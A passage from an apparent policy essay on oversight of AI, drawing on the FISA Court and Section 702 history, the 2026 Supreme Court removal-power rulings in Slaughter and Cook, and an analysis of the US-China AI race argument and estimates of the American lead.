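The report also showed that the FBI's most sensitive searches, which concern politicians, journalists, religious groups and similar subjects, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. Some of these need approval from the FBI's deputy director. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, complained in a letter to colleagues (Wyden, 2026) that two fiercely partisan officials had recently held that job. He added that an inspector general had asked the FBI to keep a spreadsheet of all the requests, and that the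 FBI had refused, saying it would need more resources. The increase may have innocent causes, but Wyden said the FBI had not explained it.

### How the FISA Court works

Congress created the FISA Court in 1978, after investigations revealed that intelligence agencies had spied on civil rights leaders and opponents of the Vietnam War. The chief justice of the Supreme Court chooses its eleven members from among federal district judges, and they serve part-time for up to seven years. They keep their ordinary judgeships for life, so a president cannot remove them, demote them or cut their pay for an unwelcome ruling.

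In its original role, the court rules on requests to watch individual targets. The government must show probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Normally only the government's lawyers appear. Police also apply for ordinary search warrants without the suspect present. A suspect who is later charged can usually contest the search in court, but most people under intelligence surveillance never learn of it.

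Between 1979 and 2012, the FISA Court refused 11 of almost 34,000 applications, and critics called it a rubber stamp. Walton, then its presiding judge, replied in 2013 that judges had required substantial changes to about a quarter of the applications in a recent three-month period. Both figures are consistent with a court that often improves applications but almost never refuses them.

The Snowden leaks led Congress to add outside advisers to the FISA Court in 2015. These advisers are lawyers with security clearances who can make arguments the government would not. At first the court could decide whether to use one, but since 2024 advisers have had to take part in every annual review of Section 702. They still have no client to consult and cannot appeal.

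Under Section 702 the judges did not approve individual targets, of whom there were 349,823 in 2025 by the government's estimate. The yearly review worked as follows:

1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence sent the court a certification. It described the kinds of intelligence they wanted and the rules for choosing targets, handling Americans' messages and searching the collection.
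2. The judges checked those rules against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. They also looked at how well each agency had followed the previous rules.
3. They either approved the certification for up to a year or ordered the government to correct it.
4. The government could then direct American communications companies to hand over the data. A company could challenge a direction before the court, and the court could hold it in contempt if it disobeyed an order.

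The judges have some leverage because agencies need a new approval every year. An agency that ignores a complaint must, within months, ask the same court for permission to continue.

### Surveillance without the court, 2001 to 2007

The 1978 Act let the president order surveillance without court approval for fifteen days after Congress declared war, which would give Congress time to change the law. Congress also allowed emergency surveillance to begin before a judge approved it, provided the government applied soon afterwards.

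On 4 October 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the programme later known as Stellarwind without relying on either provision. The NSA collected the content of international calls and emails that it linked to terrorism, and the records of far more communications inside the country. Bush's lawyers claimed that his powers as commander-in-chief, and Congress's vote to authorise force against the September 11 attackers, overrode FISA's restrictions. From early 2002 the administration told the court's presiding judge about the programme, but not the other judges.

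The government bypassed the court but left it its judges and all its powers. The court continued to process applications while the government ran the programme it most wanted to keep away from the court.

The first effective resistance came from inside the government. In March 2004 Justice Department leaders decided that part of the programme was unlawful and refused to sign its renewal. Bush renewed it anyway, but changed course when several of them and the FBI director prepared to resign. No one could have explained their departure in an election year without revealing the secret programme. After *The New York Times* exposed it in December 2005, FISA Court judge James Robertson resigned.

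The administration moved the programme under court orders in stages between 2004 and January 2007. In 2008 Congress passed Section 702, which made much of the earlier surveillance lawful and protected telephone companies from lawsuits over their cooperation. Supporters had a practical reason for the change. The House Intelligence Committee (2023) explains that the 1978 Act was not meant to cover foreigners abroad, but its definitions caught many of them because they now used American internet companies.

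Bush therefore faced few consequences for five years of surveillance outside the statute. Congress gave the agencies a broad new power, although it also required them to submit their rules to the court every year. The comparable danger for an AI statute is that a government ignores a short emergency exemption because it expects the legislature to approve a longer one later.

### What the judges found

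Once the programmes were under its authority, the court repeatedly found that agencies had broken the rules. In 2009 Judge Walton learned that the NSA had been comparing incoming phone records with a list of numbers, most of which it had no approved reason to suspect. For several months he made the agency ask the court for permission before each search.

In 2011 Judge John Bates found that the NSA was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year under Section 702, and that its handling of them violated the Fourth Amendment. The NSA changed its procedures within two months, and Bates approved the new ones. The public could not read his ruling until 2013, after Snowden's leaks.

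The FISA Court's best result came in 2017, when the NSA stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target. NSA analysts had been breaking the rules on searching those messages, and the court delayed its yearly approval of the programme while the government looked for a solution. Congress later banned this kind of collection. The judges succeeded because the NSA needed their approval and wanted the rest of the programme more than it wanted those messages.

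But the court has no investigators. In each of these cases it learned of the problem because the government reported it, sometimes years late. Walton acknowledged in 2013 that the court had to rely on the accuracy of what the government told it. Judges who are safe from dismissal can still approve something unlawful if nobody tells them about it. The PCLOB did have staff who could go to the agencies and read files, but it had no power to act on what they found.

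The FBI's searches illustrate both problems. The Brennan Center recounts that agents had looked for the communications of protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. After the court criticised these searches and Congress tightened the rules, the official count of searches fell by more than 90 per cent between 2022 and 2025, before the filtering tools came to light.

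An FBI agent who types an American's name into the database has to record a reason and get approval. If the agent instead opens everything collected from a foreign target and filters it by the people the target wrote to, the agent can end up with the same American's messages, but the system does not record a search. In August 2024, the Justice Department's auditors discovered a tool that allowed this, and the FBI switched it off in early 2025. The agencies seem to have judged filters by their form, much as the Reichsbank treated Mefo bills as trade credit because they had the right form.

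### The ruling of 17 March 2026

A year later the court found the problem again. According to press accounts that the Brennan Center summarises, the FBI was using another filtering tool, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and the NSA and the Central Intelligence Agency had similar ones. The court objected but approved Section 702 surveillance for another year.

The public has only these accounts and the remarks of politicians who have read the ruling. Wyden calls the problems major and says they directly concern Americans' constitutional rights. He has opposed the programme for years, but the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, who support it, also wanted the ruling released. At the end of April the committee's chairman, Tom Cotton, and its senior Democrat, Mark Warner, wrote to the administration asking it to publish the ruling within fifteen days, but it did not.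 *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, from the Office of Senator Ron Wyden, reproduces their letter.

The law gives the government 180 days to review significant FISA Court rulings and publish what it safely can. The deadline for this ruling was 13 September (Baratta, 2026, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*). In October Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded an explanation by 6 November and the names of the officials responsible (*Senators: US is illegally hiding a secret FISA court ruling*, 2026). On 24 November the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, sued for the ruling under the Freedom of Information Act.

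There can be good reasons for keeping parts of such a ruling secret, since a description of how the tools work could help a foreign target avoid them. The government can black out those passages, as it has in many earlier rulings it published, including the one from March 2025. A delay of a few weeks might be ordinary slowness, but it is harder to defend when the administration has met neither a request from its own allies nor a statutory deadline while asking Congress to renew the programme.

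Wyden has warned separately about a secret legal interpretation of Section 702 that several administrations have used. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) points out that other reporters had confused this with the March ruling. Members of Congress can read classified material, but they cannot discuss it with voters or with most outside experts. (Unpublished results from government tests of AI models raise a similar difficulty.)

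The court may have given its approval because the government depends on the programme. The PCLOB's staff reported that 63 per cent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025 contained information the NSA had obtained under Section 702. A judge who refused the yearly certification would cut off that source, and would be blamed if an attack followed. Or the judges may have thought they could correct the tools without stopping the programme, as they had corrected others. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without seeing the ruling.

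### The law expires

Section 702 had a sunset date, so it would expire unless Congress voted to renew it. A sunset protects oversight in a way that a board or a court cannot, because a president who dismisses overseers or leaves their seats empty still needs Congress to renew the law, and members who want reforms can withhold their votes. Sunset deadlines helped end the collection of phone records in 2015 and led to the new FBI rules in 2024.

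In April 2026 the administration wanted the law renewed without changes, but Congress could not agree and instead extended it for short periods. The last extension ran for 45 days from the end of April. In early June, Cotton and other negotiators reached a compromise on a three-year extension, which he expected nearly 70 of the 100 senators to support.

Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyal official who regulated mortgage lenders, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. Democratic support collapsed, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Cotton blamed Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, for walking away from the deal, while Wyden blamed Cotton for blocking a five-week extension with more transparency. Section 702 expired on 12 June.

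The surveillance continued. The 2008 law keeps existing orders and directions in force until they expire, and the court had approved the current certification in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) adds that the court still supervises the collection and can still make companies comply. Precedent gives companies little basis for refusing, because the court ruled in 2008 that similar orders outlived an earlier law.

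The programme therefore remains lawful only because of a court decision that the public is not allowed to read. The clause that allows this is reasonable in itself, since a sudden stop could interrupt an urgent investigation. But it let the government keep its full powers for nine months after the deadline, which cost Congress much of its leverage. Surveillance has continued past other expiry dates too. The Patriot Act's powers over business records lapsed in 2020, yet Wyden writes that the government more than quadrupled its collection under them in a year by using a loophole for older cases. A sunset clause in an AI law would need to specify exactly what stops on the expiry date, and could require the government to release the overseer's findings before any vote on renewal.

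### The renewal fight in late 2026

In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the director of the CIA asked Congress to restore Section 702, warning that delay endangered lives. The disagreement is mostly about whether agents should need a warrant to search for an American's messages.

Opponents of a warrant rule argue that the government may read what it already lawfully holds. *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the searches to FBI agents getting a suspect's tax returns from the tax authority. The comparison is imperfect, because taxpayers know they are sending their returns to the government. The paper also notes that the FISA Court has held four times that a search does not need separate approval under the Fourth Amendment. Another objection is that a warrant rule would slow agents trying to warn the victim of a foreign plot,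 though Wyden's bill has exceptions for emergencies.

In February 2025 a federal district court became the first to hold that these searches generally need a warrant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. The government's opponent in that case was a criminal defendant with his own lawyers. An ordinary court had also rejected the phone-records programme after FISA Court judges had approved it for years. These two cases are a good argument for letting someone other than the government appeal, though they don't prove that secret hearings produce worse law, and three appeals courts have upheld the underlying collection of Americans' messages with foreign targets.

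The timing mattered because Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections and take control in January 2027. Representative Jim Himes, the Democrat likely to chair the House Intelligence Committee, wants the programme renewed before then. In an interview quoted in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026), he warned that the new Congress would produce "a very different 702". Republican Senator Mike Rounds described a plan to attach the renewal to the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Members could then reject the surveillance only by voting against the whole defence bill.

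More than 25 civil society groups objected to this on 12 November. The outcome was still undecided in early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). If Congress passes nothing before 17 March, the government will generally have to return to the 1978 procedure and show probable cause for each target, which it could not do for anywhere near 350,000 people.

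A week before the law expired, two senior senators, Cotton and Grassley (2026), asked the White House to find other lawful means of watching the same targets and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to "remedy the gap". They insisted that any order be constitutional. The government can already collect a lot overseas without the FISA Court, but an order that also covered data held by companies inside the United States would revive the argument that Bush's lawyers made in 2001. The FISA Court's judges could rule on it only if someone brought them a case.

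## The 2026 Supreme Court rulings on removing independent officials

In 1935 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* that Congress could bar presidents from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) except for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court reasoned that the commission, which polices unfair business practices, mostly assisted Congress and the courts and exercised none of the president's executive power.

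Congress relied on that rule for ninety years when it created other regulators, including the NRC. On 29 June 2026 the Court overruled it but let the Federal Reserve keep its removal protection. An American AI overseer could have the same protection only if it resembled the Federal Reserve more than the FTC.

### The dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He accused neither of misconduct and wrote only that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter won in the lower courts, which were bound by a precedent on the same sentence of the FTC's statute. The Supreme Court suspended her reinstatement while it considered the case, then ruled against her six to three.

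Writing for the U.S. Supreme Court majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts starts from Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president. Presidents cannot carry out every law alone, so officials act for them. Roberts argues that because the president answers to voters for those officials, the president must be able to dismiss them. In his account, the first Congress accepted this in 1789 when it set up the first government departments, and the Court confirmed it in 1926 in a case about a postmaster in Portland, Oregon.

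Roberts then names three FTC powers he considers executive. The agency writes rules that bind companies, decides cases against them in-house, and sues them on behalf of the United States. The 1935 Court had called this kind of work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Roberts answers that an agency carrying out a law against private parties uses executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it".

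Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, pointed out that the Constitution does not say who may dismiss such officials or why. She would have left the question to Congress and the presidents who signed these protections into law. She also objected that Congress had given the agencies broad powers on the understanding that presidents would not fully control the agencies. Presidents now had those powers without that condition, which she called a "bait and switch".

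Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority but shared this worry. He wrote that Congress can delegate a power by a simple majority, but a president can veto any attempt to take it back, so recovering it may require a two-thirds vote in both houses.

### Which agencies lose their protection

The ruling formally covers only the FTC. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that members of dozens of similar bodies now probably serve at the president's pleasure. Sotomayor listed some of them:

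- the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission
- the Consumer Product Safety Commission
- the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents
- the NRC, from which Trump had already dismissed Christopher Hanson
- the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil servants' appeals against dismissal

The next day the Court declined to hear a former Merit Systems Protection Board member's case, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). That left in place an appeals court decision allowing the president to dismiss the board's members without cause.

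When the Court finds a removal protection unconstitutional, it usually strikes out that protection and leaves the rest of the statute in force, so the agency keeps its powers. If Congress created an AI licensing board whose members were protected from removal, and the courts struck down that protection, the president would probably control the licences.

### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

On 20 August 2025 Bill Pulte, the housing finance regulator, publicly accused Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the Fed, she had claimed two homes at once as her main residence. Less than half an hour later Trump posted "Cook must resign, now!!!" on social media. On 25 August he declared her dismissed, although her term ran until 2038. No president had ever tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111-year history.

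A district court ordered that Cook stay in office while she contested the dismissal, and the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the three *Slaughter* dissenters to refuse, by five votes to four. The majority rejected three arguments that would have made the Fed's protection almost worthless:

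- *Courts cannot review the president's reasons.* The majority held that judges must decide what the statute means by "cause".
- *Almost any concern about a governor's conduct or competence is enough.* The majority required a "substantial threshold", which depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. Judges should ask whether the governor is really unfit or whether the president just wants a "more congenial" replacement.
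- *Courts cannot keep a governor in office during a lawsuit.* The majority held that they can if the governor's case looks strong enough.

Cook won on narrower grounds. The president owed her an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for responding. A social media post did not provide these. The Court did not decide whether she had committed fraud or whether the alleged fraud would justify dismissal, and the record did not include the mortgage documents. Trump may try to remove her again if he follows the proper procedure.

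The power to keep an official in office during a lawsuit would be especially valuable to an AI overseer. Slaughter was out of office while the Supreme Court considered her case, but Cook kept her seat. Reinstating the head of an AI testing body a year later would not undo a release that an acting head had approved in the meantime.

### Why the Federal Reserve was different

Roberts based the exception mainly on history. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second Bank in 1816, and presidents controlled neither. Private shareholders chose 20 of the Second Bank's 25 directors. Alexander Hamilton, who proposed the First Bank, feared that even a suspicion of political manipulation would ruin its credit. Roberts concluded that the Fed continues this tradition of keeping monetary policy away from politicians.

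He also pointed to the Fed's unusual structure. It sets its own budget, commercial banks own its twelve regional banks, and representatives of the regional banks vote on interest rates.

Justice Clarence Thomas called the comparison with the early banks wrong. They did not officially set monetary policy or regulate other banks, and they had no power to govern anyone. In his account the Fed's designers looked to Europe. Paul Warburg, the most important of them, described the Reichsbank in 1907 as "the most perfect organization of its kind". (The German chancellor could give the Reichsbank orders at the time, so it was an odd model for an independent bank.)

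Justice Amy Coney Barrett also dissented. She thought the Court should not have ruled on whether the Fed's protection was constitutional, because the government had not challenged it. She also found the exception hard to reconcile with *Slaughter*, which she had joined. If every agency that enforces a law against private parties uses executive power, the Fed does so whenever it fines a bank. The majority never explains why the rule in *Slaughter* does not apply to those fines.

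Kavanaugh gave a more practical reason for settling the question, writing that even temporary doubt about the Fed's status could cause turmoil in the American and world economies. The prospect of economic harm from overriding the Fed's independence seems to have influenced a court as well as a president. The historical argument seems too thin to have persuaded five justices if investors had not cared about the result, though nobody can know that from the opinions.

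### Could an AI overseer fit the exception?

#### History

The early republic had nothing like AI testing. Sotomayor's best examples of partly independent agencies from the 1790s were boards that dealt with the mint, war debts and repayment of the national debt. Roberts rejected these examples because he thought the president could remove the boards' members, or at least end their service on the boards.

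More recent practice would not help either. Roberts compared independent commissions to the legislative veto, which let Congress cancel executive decisions. Congress enacted nearly 300 legislative veto provisions over fifty years before the Court struck down the veto in 1983. Nuclear licensing may be the closest precedent for licensing AI models, but it began only in the twentieth century, and Sotomayor expects the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's members to lose their protection from removal.

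A body that only informs Congress would have a better argument. Roberts accepts that not every office Congress creates has executive power, and cites a 1976 ruling that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" may simply help Congress to legislate. (He adds that Congress also chartered the Boy Scouts.)

#### The kind of power

The table applies the reasoning in *Slaughter* to four possible federal bodies. The Court has not ruled on any of them.

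| Type of overseer | What it could do | Could Congress protect its members from dismissal? |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing body | Stop a developer releasing a model | Almost certainly not, because it would enforce a law against private companies |
| Body that sets compulsory standards | Write tests that developers must pass | Almost certainly not, because it would write binding rules |
| Reporting body with a right of access | Make developers open their models to inspection, then report to Congress | Unclear |
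| Voluntary testing or standards body | Publish tests and examine models that developers submit | Probably, if it had no other powers |

The reporting body is the hard case because *Slaughter* describes investigative powers as "quintessentially executive" but, in its passage on the 1976 ruling, allows that some investigations may only assist Congress. Much may depend on whether the body could force a company to hand over a model. A body that had to ask Congress to issue a subpoena would probably have a stronger claim to protection from removal than one that could fine a company for refusing, but it would get its information more slowly.

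If Demis Hassabis's proposed standards body were a federal agency, its officials might qualify for removal protection while companies submitted their models voluntarily. Their claim to protection would weaken once the body's approval became a condition of release in the United States, because it would then have the power of a licensing body. The statute would also have to state the protection expressly, since an appeals court refused to infer it for the PCLOB.

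#### Structure

Congress could copy parts of the Fed's structure, such as its long, staggered terms and its control over its own budget, but neither is likely to be enough. FTC commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was funded outside Congress's annual budget when the Court let the president dismiss its director at will in 2020.

Copying the Fed's ownership structure might make an AI overseer look more like the Fed to a judge, but it would make the overseer less independent of the companies it is supposed to examine. Commercial banks own the regional Reserve Banks, so the equivalent would be an overseer partly owned by AI companies.

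Congress might also try having the Fed itself oversee AI. In a footnote, the majority wrote that it did not suggest Congress could give the Fed new powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Jones Day's *SCOTUS*, a law firm's summary, treats this as a prohibition. The footnote is more cautious, but the attempt would probably fail because a power to block dangerous models would have so little to do with interest rates.

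### What the rulings leave open

Slaughter was a principal officer, with only the president above her. An AI testing centre inside a government department would probably be led by an inferior officer, who works under a more senior official. The Court has twice allowed Congress to restrict the dismissal of certain inferior officers, and *Slaughter* did not explicitly overrule those cases. The Congressional Research Service thinks the ruling still raises the question of whether presidents can now dismiss such officers directly. Even if the protection survives, the president may be able to dismiss the officer's superior, who might have the power to overrule a test result.

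The position of ordinary civil servants is also uncertain. Roberts quotes James Madison's description of a "chain of dependence" from the lowest officers to the president. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the ruling was so broad that it could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. The Court has not gone that far, but Gorsuch noted that a 2026 regulation had already moved tens of thousands of additional posts into a category without the usual protection against dismissal. Weaker protection for staff could affect an AI overseer more than the loss of a board member, because the staff would run the tests and record the results.

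The next dispute may be over the Fed's regulatory powers. The Fed can fine banks up to a million dollars a day for breaking its reporting rules, ban individuals from working in banking and limit debit-card fees. Barrett asked whether all such powers are related closely enough to monetary policy and, if not, whether they survive only because they already exist. The majority upheld the Fed "with its existing enforcement authorities", which suggests that these powers are safe for now.

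The Court also left open whether Congress can protect from removal the judges of specialised courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court. If it can, such a court might hear appeals over AI licences. It could reverse a bad refusal, but it could act only after someone brought a case, and a developer would have no reason to challenge the government's decision to clear its model.

### The case for presidential control

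The main argument for presidential control is that voters can punish a president but not a commissioner who is protected from removal. If commissioners wrongly blocked a frontier model, the president could truthfully deny responsibility, much as Canada's finance minister did over interest rates in the late 1950s.

Agencies that are independent of the president are still subject to politics. Roberts argues that they often become more responsive to Congress, which controls their budgets. A statute meant to protect impartial regulators also covered William Humphrey, whose dismissal led to the 1935 case. Gorsuch describes him as a party loyalist with links to a timber industry that the FTC had investigated.

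Roberts also had a good objection to Slaughter's alternative, which was to let Congress restrict dismissals whenever that was reasonable. He thought this would let Congress take most of the Justice Department out of the president's control, and she offered no clear limit. Caruso (2026), writing for a legal group that supports the ruling, makes the related complaint in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* that commissioners could set policy, bring cases and decide them with no meaningful check on their power.

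Roberts himself gave the best reply in *Cook*, where he wrote that if any alleged misstep could justify dismissal, the threat would weigh on a governor deciding "what to say and how to vote". It would weigh on a nuclear or AI regulator too, and voters cannot hold a president responsible for a warning that an official was too afraid to give.

### Was removal protection the main safeguard?

There is some evidence that independence never depended mainly on removal protection. The statutes governing the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Election Commission do not expressly protect commissioners from dismissal, yet Gorsuch observes that both bodies were generally independent in practice until this ruling. Presidents also had some influence over protected commissions. They often choose the chair and can influence the budget, and Sotomayor notes that the FTC's priorities shifted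 from one administration to the next. A removal rule would not have prevented pressure such as Rajan's departure in India or the deadlines that Trump imposed on the NRC.

The Securities and Exchange Commission is weaker evidence than it looks. Courts and presidents had acted as if its members were protected, partly because *Humphrey's Executor* made such protection seem normal. That informal restraint will be harder to maintain now that the Court has ruled that presidents may dismiss such officials.

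Other safeguards depend on removal protection. A law can reserve seats for the opposition party, but without that protection a president can fire whoever holds them and leave the seats empty. The FTC was designed for five commissioners from more than one party, but after the dismissals and a resignation it had two, both Republicans.

Congress can still write rules about how an agency decides. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorums and supermajority votes, which could require support from members of both parties, but warns that they may slow an agency down or stop it from acting. If an AI developer needs an oversight board's approval before releasing a model, a board without a quorum blocks the release. But if the developer may go ahead unless the board objects, a president can let every model be released by leaving the board with too few members to act.

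## The China race argument and its pressure on an AI regulator

American presidents may now dismiss the members of most independent agencies at will, and the China race argument can give them a reason to. A president is more likely to overrule an AI overseer if a delay seems to help China, and the argument makes almost any delay seem to do so. People who make this argument have serious points about security, but how much a delay would help China depends partly on how far ahead America is, and estimates of that lead vary widely.

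### The argument for speed

In June 2026, David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", warned on television that "an FDA for AI" could lose America the race with China. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a new medicine. Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months, so "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

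White House policy has rested on the same idea since January 2025, when President Trump rescinded his predecessor's AI safeguards as a threat to "American technological leadership". His replacement order promised to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) collects many such statements to argue against them. One is from Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to "outrace" China and not burden developers with European-style rules. OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and complained about state AI laws in the same submission.

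In *AI and the American Dream*, his June testimony to a Senate committee, David Feith (2026), a fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank, explains why losing the race would matter. He argues that AI lets armies pick out individual targets, as Israel did when it struck dozens of Iranian military and nuclear leaders in 2025. It also lets governments track and coerce individuals in ways that twentieth-century dictators could not. The leading country will therefore influence whether AI strengthens governments that answer to courts and voters or governments that don't. Feith was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports, not against a domestic regulator. He mentions light-touch rules at home only to say that export controls are compatible with them.

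The weak safeguards on Chinese models strengthen the case. Most Chinese labs release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested one from the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model never refused in ten tasks that asked it to turn software flaws into working attacks, and that it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. If a delay in Washington sends customers to models like this, the world may become less safe even if the Chinese government never misuses one.

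The argument needs three things to be true:

- The American lead is small.
- Regulation costs time.
- Lost time costs security.

### How large is the lead?

Researchers usually measure the lead by finding when an American model first reached a Chinese or open-weight model's score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, does this with an index of general ability, and the research group Epoch AI uses its own index. CAISI runs some private tests, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. It also tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

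Others, including Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, look only at hacking skill. Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, cites a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 public and private tests.

| Source | Model | Ability tested | Months behind |
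|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Watch, on tests in April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Hacking | About 6 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Best open-weight models | General | 4 on average |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 |
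| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models | Various | 4 to 6 on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

The choice of test explains much of the spread. A developer can train a model, deliberately or not, on the questions in a public test, which makes the model look better than it is. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, rebuilt its main index so that 60 per cent of it came from private tests or tests with hidden answers. The gap between the best closed and open-weight models then grew from 3 points to 12. The new index also measured different skills, so hiding the questions or answers may not account for all of the change.

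The most recent figure, Raschka's, is also the smallest. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later. The figure grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so it depends on the date of measurement. It also covers only publicly available models, and American labs may have stronger ones in private.

A lead of three to eight months fits most of these measurements, and Sacks's estimate is near the top of that range. The first premise is therefore true, but a two-month hold could use up most of the lead if it is three months, or only a quarter if it is eight.

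### Does less regulation bring more security?

Abiri accepts that AI raises real security problems but does not think deregulation solves them. He rejects all three claims that he thinks would have to be true for it to do so: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow companies enough to matter, and that being first adds more security than hurried deployment takes away.

Abiri's most detailed evidence is on the first point. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. America had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted almost twelve times as much private investment in 2024. But costs were falling fast, developers were publishing their models, and researchers took their knowledge with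 them when they changed jobs. Abiri concludes that deregulation creates permanent risks in return for a temporary advantage.

Those figures come from a time when the gap was unusually small. *How far behind are open models?* puts the smallest gap around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Nearly two years later, America was still a few months ahead, with entirely different models. If a country always stays four months ahead, its lead is lasting even though each model's advantage is brief.

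On the second point, Abiri argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that environmental standards helped to create carmakers such as Tesla. This is a reasonable defence of regulation in general, but it does little to help an overseer justify holding back a finished model, because a two-month hold delays release by two months even if the rules are clear.

Those months may still set American developers back less than Sacks implies. A developer can train its next model while the overseer tests the finished one. If every American model came out two months late, the lead in released models would shrink by two months in total, not per model. The developer would lose revenue and some of what it learns from users, which could slow later models a little. A rule that stopped training, or stopped the company from using a model internally, would set developers back much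 more.

A hold on release could even slow Chinese developers. According to McGuire, they send American models hundreds of thousands or millions of questions and train their own models on the answers, a practice known as distillation. They can't do this with an unreleased model. Distillation replaces only part of the training process, so a two-month hold would probably delay them by less than two months.

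The third premise is the hardest to judge. Abiri expects weak regulation to leave a country exposed to cyberattacks and mass disinformation in the near term, then to biological weapons, and eventually to AI systems that no one can control. These dangers threaten the country that built the model as well as its rivals. But an American overseer cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a similar model a few months later, so the benefits of a hold are temporary too.

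A few months can still be useful. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, found in 2026 that defenders had "a short window to prepare" before the latest hacking capabilities became available without safeguards (Import AI, 2026). During a hold on a new model's release, an overseer could let software companies use the model to find and fix flaws in their software. Withholding it from them as well would waste part of that window.

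### Are both countries running the same race?

Some researchers doubt that America and China are competing for the same thing. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a Chinese strategy based on cheap, open models. Wide use helps developers improve the models, which attracts more users. By March 2026, people had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. DW, the German broadcaster, also describes Chinese companies focusing on "good enough" technology because American export controls limit their access to the best chips.

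If wide adoption decides the contest, price and availability may matter more than a two-month delay to the most advanced American model. But Luong's findings are only partly reassuring for regulators, because the same open approach has helped Chinese labs stay close to the frontier with fewer chips. They may therefore be competing on both adoption and capability.

China also regulates its own developers. In 2023 it dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI but kept security assessments, algorithm filings and controls on content. Abiri takes the dropped requirement as evidence that Beijing also gives up oversight for speed. The rules that remained, however, are evidence that a government can believe it is in a race and still impose checks on companies. Those rules protect the party's control of information at least as much as public safety, so they are a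 poor model for an independent overseer.

### The answer from race proponents

Feith and McGuire would reply to Abiri that the American lead is shrinking because the government fails to protect it. Feith reports that the best chips from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, are five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, its main Chinese rival. He expects Huawei to produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Some of these figures come from McGuire, who, like Feith, favours tighter controls, but Chinese AI companies have themselves complained publicly of chip shortages.

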